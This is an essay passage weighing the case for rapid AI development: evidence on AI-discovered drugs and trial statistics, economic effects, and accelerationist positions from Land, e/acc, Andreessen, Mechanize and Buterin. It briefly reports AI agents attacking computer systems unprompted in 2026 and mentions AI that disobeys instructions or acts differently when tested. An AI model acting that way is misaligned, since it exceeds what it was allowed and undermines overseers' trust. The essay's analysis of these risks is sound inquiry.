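Narayanan has since attached a condition to the forecast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He also acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. The condition is reasonable, but Amodei expects exactly this kind of self-improvement. Apart from that case, the two sides disagree more about whether anyone will build powerful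 AI soon than about what would follow from it.

### From discovery to the patient

Biology provides the best test so far, because a drug has to pass through stages that anyone can follow. In *AI治病，走到哪一步了？*, the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech (2026) described two results that appeared within two days of each other in August. On 18 August, Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude used specialised programs to design new proteins that attached to several target proteins. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein, so this is a useful first step, but it does not show whether the new proteins would be safe or effective in a patient.

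On the 19th the drug companies Moderna and Merck announced that a personalised vaccine against melanoma, a skin cancer, had met its main goal in a phase III trial, the last and largest stage of testing. One step in the vaccine's design uses machine learning. The result is much stronger evidence of a medical benefit than the protein experiment, but much weaker evidence that AI was responsible. The trial compared patients who received the vaccine with patients who did not. It didn't test how well a vaccine designed without machine learning would have worked.

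Amodei had written on X a few days earlier that talk of AI curing cancer had become more of a cliché than an inspiration, and that most people considered it deceptive.

#### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has the best claim to having been discovered by AI. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target, TNIK, and the molecule to target it with. The disease scars the lungs and has no cure. The drug's phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous public tally, reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose. In the placebo group it fell by about 20 millilitres.

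That is encouraging, since patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But each group had fewer than twenty people, so a few unusual patients could shift the average a lot, and twelve weeks is too short to tell whether the drug helps patients live longer.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a larger, phase III trial. The company plans to follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each. The last measurements would come in September 2027 if all the patients had started on the first day, but recruiting them will take additional time.

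#### Zasocitinib

The psoriasis drug zasocitinib is closer to approval. In a phase III trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5 per cent of patients after 16 weeks, against 13.9 per cent for deucravacitinib, a rival drug already on sale. Stein Gold, who led the trial, thinks the new drug acts more selectively and blocks an inflammatory signal for longer (*Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

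People disagree about whether to call zasocitinib an AI drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that the drug's discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and that the label has no agreed standard. Because the design work dates from around 2016 and researchers already knew which protein to target, zasocitinib is poor evidence for what the AI of 2026 can do. It is better evidence about the rest of the process, since a drug with a large and easily measured effect will have taken about eleven years to get from early design to an FDA decision.

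#### What patients can get now

By late November 2026, neither the FDA nor its European counterpart had approved a drug discovered by AI. The AI that patients encounter mostly processes information. The FDA has authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, and most help doctors read scans. Of the 950 such devices in a 2025 study cited by DeepTech, 723 were for radiology. Earlier diagnosis can save lives, but only when doctors have a treatment to offer.

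The FDA also says it has received more than 500 applications for drugs and other biological products with some AI component since 2016. The AI may have predicted a dose, analysed trial results or checked the quality of a factory's output, so the figure shows that drug companies use AI widely, not that AI invented 500 drugs. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) wrote of the industry's promises that "Rhetoric is no substitute for results" in a September article headlined *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

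### Why trials remain slow

A drug that enters human testing usually fails. AIAIAI.FYI reproduces the FDA's figures:

| Phase | People tested | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: signs that it works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3: comparison with alternatives | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

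Multiplying the shares gives a 6 or 7 per cent chance of passing all three phases. Together, the phases take roughly two to seven years before the FDA begins its review.

These figures give a benchmark for AI. By July 2025, 63 companies had put 117 AI-assisted drug candidates into human trials. If these do no better than ordinary candidates, seven or eight should still get through phase 3, so the first approval of an AI drug will not show that AI has made drug development more successful. Researchers will have to compare pass rates, and they have few results so far. Companies have abandoned some AI candidates, including one in phase 1 and another that failed in phase 2a.

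AI could produce more medicines by finding candidates faster or by finding better ones. If it doubled the number of candidates, companies would need twice as many trials and patients to get twice as many drugs. If it raised the pass rate in phase 2 from 33 to 66 per cent, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many drugs, and fewer patients would take drugs that don't work. Most of the evidence so far is about finding candidates. The Claude experiment and the 117 candidates suggest that this early work has become easier, but nobody has shown that candidates found with AI succeed more often in later trial phases.

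Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. If *d* is the difference between the treated and untreated groups, divided by the usual spread between patients, a trial needs roughly

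16 / *d*²

patients in each group. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a *d* of 0.8 needs only 25. Amodei also cites the messenger-RNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks that they could have done it in about two, and that about a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works very well.

But a stronger drug does not shorten every part of a trial. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. Takeda has phase III results from nearly 3,000 patients for its drug zasocitinib. The length of a trial is harder to reduce than the number of patients. Rentosertib's 52 weeks of treatment already take up Amodei's year, and researchers would need even longer to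 learn whether a drug slows ageing. The vaccine trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus.

Amodei hopes that researchers studying ageing will find reliable early signs in the body, so that they don't have to wait decades for results. But to be sure that a change in someone's blood predicts a longer life, they first have to follow people long enough to see who lives longer.

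### Poverty, prices and who gains

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease. He thinks intelligence helps much more with inventing things than with running an economy, where corruption, weak institutions and distrust get in the way. He put average annual income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he called a "dream scenario", poor countries' economies would grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He wrote that this would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level in 5 to 10 years.

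Only the ten-year end of that range is right. At 20 per cent a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's roughly $13,000. If he meant growth in the whole economy, population growth would slow the rise per person. His precedent is the 10 per cent a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century, which would turn $2,000 into $5,200 in a decade.

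The measured effects are much smaller. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observes that US economic growth has been average, that unemployment is below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. They had earlier cited an August 2024 survey that found 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have risen by at most 3.5 per cent.

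The survey is more than two years old, and people now use far more capable systems, but the figures for growth and jobs match what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They are evidence against the view that each improvement in AI would quickly make everyone richer. They are still consistent with Amodei's prediction, because his 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI exists, and he too expected existing institutions to slow its effects at first.

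National averages also don't show who gained. Rising wages in jobs exposed to AI are reassuring, but they don't prove that AI caused the increase, and US growth figures don't measure poverty in Africa. To find out whether AI has reduced scarcity, economists would have to compare how much food, housing and medicine poor households can afford with what they could have afforded without AI.

Increasing an economy's output, even with a superintelligence, would not settle who can buy or claim it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles a country's output from 100 to 200 while the share paid to workers as wages falls from 60 to 25 per cent. Total wages then fall from 60 to 50. The owners of the machines receive the rest, unless the government taxes them or the workers own shares.

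The same gap exists in medicine. Amodei calls it a "terrible moral failure" if AI makes rich countries richer and healthier while doing little for poor ones. He guesses that perhaps half the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Technology can help by making treatments easier to deliver. A malaria vaccine that people needed only once would be much simpler to provide than a drug they need each time they fall ill, but somebody would still have to pay for it, and some people would refuse it.

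AI could also make it harder for poor countries to catch up. The East Asian economies that Amodei admires grew by exporting manufactured goods, at first made largely by low-paid workers. If machines become cheaper than those workers, countries that have not yet industrialised may lose the chance to grow this way. Amodei acknowledges that automation poses this kind of challenge and leaves the solution to economists and governments.

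He is even more cautious about tyranny and war. He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to advance democracy or peace, since it can help both sides of a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier.

Harm may spread faster than these benefits because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, someone who uses AI for an attack does not have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator first. Accelerating AI development could therefore bring the harms forward by more than the benefits.

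### What would fulfil the promise

*Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counts a disease as cured only if AI chose both the target and the molecule, a regulator approved the drug, and the drug eliminates the disease or durably reverses it. By this strict test, the count on 25 November was zero. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum welcomes the surge of investment in the field but is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years, because too much about biology remains unknown. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has raised billions of dollars but had not tested a drug in a human as of November.

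The test is too strict because it excludes treatments that save lives without curing the disease. Deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half, as Amodei notes, though doctors still cannot cure most of it. An AI-designed drug that controlled a fatal illness for decades would fail the test, even though it would save many lives. The test is also too lenient, because a cure for one rare disease would pass it but barely change the daily death toll.

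Death rates are the better measure, since the case for haste is based on the number of people who die. To cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent in ten years, as Amodei's forecast implies, the death rate would have to fall by about 26 per cent a year instead of 2. A fall that fast would be obvious, but on his timetable it should not have appeared yet. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, his forecast will not clearly have failed until about 2037. The pass rates of AI-designed drugs should give an earlier indication. If far more than a third of them get through phase 2, and they then do well in phase 3, that will be the first good sign that AI is improving medicines as well as finding more candidates to test.

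## Later accelerationists compared with the early argument

Today, people who want companies to build AI as fast as possible often call themselves accelerationists. The word comes from a philosophical tradition that had little to do with the Extropians, and its best-known theorist did not expect acceleration to be good for people.

### Nick Land and the word

In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land was a leading figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a circle of students and writers at the University of Warwick. He wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future," which Dean (2017) uses as an epigraph to *Notes on Blacceleration*.

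Land explained his idea by describing capitalism as a feedback loop in which trade pays for industry, industry produces more to trade, and each round speeds up the next. A thermostat does the opposite, correcting any drift from its setting to keep a room at the same temperature. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) wrote that capitalism's process has no purpose except its own growth, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

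Others had wanted to speed capitalism up for different reasons. Marx said in 1848 that he supported free trade because it would hasten the revolution. The critic Benjamin Noys later named the tendency "accelerationism", disapprovingly. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to claim it for a left-wing politics that would keep technological progress and get rid of capitalism. Land replied that anything able to keep feeding acceleration is capital "by essence". His reply settles the dispute by definition, without evidence that another kind of economy couldn't innovate.

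Yudkowsky also relied on positive feedback, but he wanted a superintelligence so that it could find out what was right, whereas Land thought there was nothing to find out. Land's main contribution to the case against slowing down is his claim that events are leaving people less and less time to decide, so institutions agree on a problem too late to act on it. If that is true, it is also a good reason for governments to prepare ways of slowing AI before they need them.

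### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022 with a post by a user called Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several readers asked what e/acc was. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* identifies the user as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the computing company Extropic. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes the risks of AI seriously.

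That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, based the movement on physics. They argued roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy from its surroundings and turns it into entropy, or disorder. They took this idea from the physicist Jeremy England.
2. The universe therefore favours life, which captures energy and copies itself, and especially intelligent life, which finds new sources of energy.
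3. Companies and states compete for resources in a similar way, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. People should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

Even if the universe favours such civilisations, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body feed younger living things. Thermodynamics also gives the direction of change but not its speed, so it can't show that superintelligence should arrive in 2030 rather than 2060.

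Verdon and bayeslord based their case for markets on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which relates the rise in a population's average fitness to how much its members vary. In a simple version, *pᵢ* is the share of the population that belongs to type *i*, *rᵢ* is that type's growth rate, and *r̄* is the average growth rate. Then

d*r̄*/d*t* = Σ *pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)².

Verdon and bayeslord concluded that regulators hold progress back by making companies more alike. For example, if half of an economy's companies grow by 2 per cent a year and half by 6 per cent, average growth starts at 4 per cent and rises by 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster companies become a larger share of the economy. If every company grew by 4 per cent, the average would stay the same.

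But selection improves a population only if the successes outlive the failures. If one company's superintelligence killed everyone, the careful companies would disappear too. The theorem is also about growth, and a company can grow quickly without making anyone healthier.

Verdon and bayeslord said they had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and thought intelligence would have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars. They compared fear of machine successors to a species fearing its own evolutionary offshoots. They weren't worried that the successors might feel nothing, because they expected unconscious minds to lose out to conscious ones, but they offered no evidence that consciousness gives a mind an advantage. Yudkowsky had also been willing to let machines replace people, but only if a superintelligence found that this was right.

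These notes don't mention the daily death toll or a cure for any disease. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes another e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If so, e/acc supporters can at most affect when the future arrives, and they need some other reason to want it sooner.

### Andreessen and the charge of murder

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave a humanitarian reason for accelerating AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he promised every child an "infinitely patient" tutor and predicted that AI would help people with everything from "curing all diseases" to travelling between the stars.

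He called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error". He wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a machine doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program can beat its opponent without having feelings about winning, and the OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems in 2026 without anyone asking them to weren't alive either.

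Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated the essay, pointed out that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when listing its benefits but as mere code when discussing its dangers. Jacobs does not expect AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen answered that fear mainly by calling the people who hold it a cult.

Andreessen made a stronger point when he asked what would falsify the prediction of catastrophe. Researchers can't build a superintelligence to find out whether it would kill everyone, but they can test some of the claims behind the fear, such as whether AI systems disobey instructions or behave differently when they detect a test.

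In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) turned the premise that delay does harm into an accusation. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end.

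Some of Andreessen's own examples support Fortune's first question. He mentioned deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and narrower systems might prevent many of these without anyone building a superintelligence. A limit on the most capable models could still do harm by delaying some treatments, but Andreessen considered only this harm and not the dangers a limit might reduce. He listed "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, and if AI poses no danger to humanity, a delay that postpones a cure does only harm.

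*Guys I might be an e/acc*, a post on LessWrong, compares the deaths that would occur during a pause in AI development with those the pause would prevent. The author supposes that a ten-year pause would cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. At 60 million deaths a year, 600 million people would die during the pause. Halving the risk to eight billion people would save an expected 400 million. The pause would therefore result in an expected net loss of 200 million lives, provided superintelligence would end death as soon as it arrived.

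The answer changes if the pause cuts the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points. Commenters objected that such rough guesses could not support so close a result, and the author agreed, ending up "extremely weakly" against a pause. One also asked why the author counted deaths instead of years of life. If everyone would die in a single catastrophe, postponing it by ten years gives billions of people another decade but doesn't reduce the number of deaths. The author took the name e/acc from Verdon's movement, but the reasoning is much closer to Yudkowsky's worry about his grandparents than to Verdon's physics.

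### Full automation as destiny

The founders of Mechanize, Matthew Barnett's automation start-up, think people have very little choice about where technology goes. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compared humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

As evidence, they point to inventions that several people made independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, money, tax officials and cities laid out on grids.

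The founders consider some apparent counterexamples. They think countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and therefore spread. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so they think it is too early to say that restraint has worked. AI is useful almost everywhere and brings benefits quickly, so they expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind.

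Nuclear weapons support the inevitability argument less well than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them, although many others could have built them. Simultaneous invention shows that a technology would soon have appeared without its inventor, but not that governments acting together couldn't delay one for ten years. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible. The argument about lives lost to delay depends entirely on when the technology arrives, so they can't use inevitability to dismiss a pause. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, also rejects their determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

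The founders spend much less time on whether full automation would be good. They mention cures that could extend billions of lives, an end to chronic pain and a greater capacity for joy, but they don't discuss whether the machines might kill people or who would own them. Barnett has weighed the danger only in his separate essays on delay. The founders' essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable".

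Andreessen and the Mechanize founders both want faster AI development, but they disagree about what it will do to jobs. Andreessen thinks technology will always create more work for people, citing comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others. The Mechanize founders expect machines to replace people in virtually every job. Comparative advantage doesn't rule that out, because it doesn't guarantee that people could still earn enough to buy food.

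### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes both the harm of delay and the risk of extinction seriously. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he wrote that the costs of even a decade of delay are "incredibly high", and pointed to a century in which life expectancy rose enormously despite two world wars. He also cited a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers, on average, put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 5 to 10 per cent.

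He did not think markets would choose the right technologies by themselves. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and public support. He proposed d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Its supporters would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers:

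- Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, sewage monitoring and faster vaccines would protect people against pandemics.
- Local supplies of essentials would help them survive a war that cut off trade.
- Secure chips and cryptography would protect their money and data.
- Shared fact-checking tools would help them recognise scams and false claims.

Buterin thinks such defences also protect freedom, because people who can defend themselves have less need for a powerful central authority. He attributes part of Switzerland's success with local self-government to its mountains. He admits that some technologies help both attackers and defenders.

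Superintelligence is a harder problem for him, since he distrusts both a single world authority and a balance between many competing AIs. In all nine of his small online polls, most respondents preferred delaying AI by ten years for everyone to letting any one group monopolize it. His work on Ethereum made him doubt that a balance would last. One program once ran more than 70 per cent of the network, and it took a deliberate campaign to bring its share below 45 per cent. He also fears that even friendly superintelligences would keep humans as pets.

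He hopes instead that people will merge with AI, first through brain implants and eventually by uploading their minds. Yudkowsky's objection to den Otter's uploading plan applies here too, because someone would have to hold AI back in the meantime. Nielsen warns that enhancing human brains might help against a rogue superintelligence but could also give people new ways to do harm.

In January 2025 Buterin proposed holding AI back, first by making people legally liable for harm. If that weren't enough, Bitcoinist reports, he would require the most powerful AI computers to have weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. These bodies could withhold their signatures to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would give a few institutions the kind of central power he usually distrusts, though the power to stop machines is narrower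 than the power to build and run them.

### The positions against the five premises

The table compares these writers' arguments with the original case for haste. "Not argued" means the position does not rely on the premise.

| Position | Benefit | Cost of delay | Competing danger | Benevolence | No safe slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Singularitarians, 1996–2000 | Accepted, and very fast | Accepted | Nanowar | First assumed, then a gamble worth taking | Accepted |
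| Land | Not argued | Not argued | Not argued | Rejected: the process does not serve people | Accepted: there is no time left to decide |
| Verdon and bayeslord | Growth and intelligence, not cures | Not argued | Stagnation | Machine successors are welcome | Accepted: central control fails |
| Andreessen | Accepted | Accepted, as "murder" | Chinese dominance | Unnecessary: people control AI | Accepted: a ban would need tyranny |
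| Mechanize founders | Accepted | Implied by the cures | Not argued | Not discussed | Delay is possible, prevention is not |
| Buterin | Accepted | Accepted | Pandemics and attacks, met with defences | Doubted | Rejected if a short pause is needed |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Accepted if the launch succeeds | Accepted for people now alive | Possible, but ordinary death is enough | A risk that research can reduce | Rejected in part: a short, careful pause can help |
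| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Only from an aligned machine | Outweighed by extinction | Superintelligence is itself the danger | Rejected | Rejected: governments can enforce a treaty |

The early Singularitarians wanted a few dedicated people to bring about a single decisive event for the good of everyone. Yudkowsky planned to use companies' desire for profit, but only to pay for the tools his small team would use to build the seed AI. Andreessen trusts the profit motive to distribute AI as well as develop it. He argues that companies will sell AI to everyone because that is how they make the most money, and he cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. This argument works well for cars and phones but is less convincing for a superintelligence, which might be worth more to its owners if they kept it to themselves.

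Yudkowsky also took the risk of disaster more seriously than Andreessen does, and presented speed as the least bad option. Andreessen denies the danger, which makes his case simpler but more fragile. If the risk were even a few per cent, he would have to weigh the lives AI could save against the lives it could end.

Andreessen does warn of a competing danger, that China might win the race for AI and spread its system of surveillance around the world. Many people would find that terrible, but humanity would survive it, unlike the nanowar Yudkowsky feared, so it can't justify accepting as high a risk of extinction.

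### Who had read the early texts

These similarities don't show that the later writers took their ideas from the Extropians. None of the later texts compared here cites the case for haste that Yudkowsky made from 1996 to 2000. The later writers may have read it anyway, but they mostly acknowledge other influences.

Verdon and bayeslord credited Jeremy England's physics and Nick Land's view of capitalism, and contrasted their movement with transhumanism. The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, could come from physics alone, although it sounds like a tribute to the Extropians. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* quotes the company's announcement that it is building computers based on thermodynamics.

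Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of more than fifty "patron saints". It includes Land, Beff Jezos and Kurzweil, but not Good, Vinge, More or Yudkowsky. He took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reversed its meaning, writing that the machine "serves us". His June essay links to an article by Yudkowsky only as an example of an extreme opponent.

The later accelerationists' best-documented connections are to the more cautious members of the old circle. Barnett has argued against using Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" to justify delay. Buterin thanked Soares for comments on his essay and traced d/acc to differential technological development, which Bostrom had proposed in 2002.

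### Money and politics in 2025 and 2026

In 2000, one of the Singularity Institute's three founders was funding it. The people who argue for speed today include investors and company founders who could become much richer if they get their way, as Jacobs pointed out about Andreessen. Their financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but they have far more money to promote them than the institute did.

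They have also had allies in the US government. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that made American dominance in AI a goal of federal policy, and in December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI. The government has argued for speed mainly as a way to compete with other countries, which is much closer to Andreessen's argument about China than to the argument about people dying while they wait.

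Congress was harder to persuade, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The following month Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in February 2026. By November Brockman and Altman were proposing limits on superintelligence.

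Accelerationists also disagree among themselves about steering. In April 2026 Andreessen's firm published a debate in which Verdon and Buterin discussed whether people can or should direct AI progress, under the title *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*

The dispute is partly about what "fast" means. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a defence of the July letter from AI company employees, argues that most of the letter's opponents want progress that is very fast by historical standards but much slower than a superintelligence might make it. Most of the signatories also want better doctors and better science. The post quotes Daniel Eth, who compares their request to asking that nobody fit a car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

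This fits Andreessen's promises of tutors, medicines and steady jobs better than the Mechanize founders' goal of having machines do all the work. Some of today's accelerationists may therefore want less than Yudkowsky did in 2000, and could get much of it without a superintelligence.
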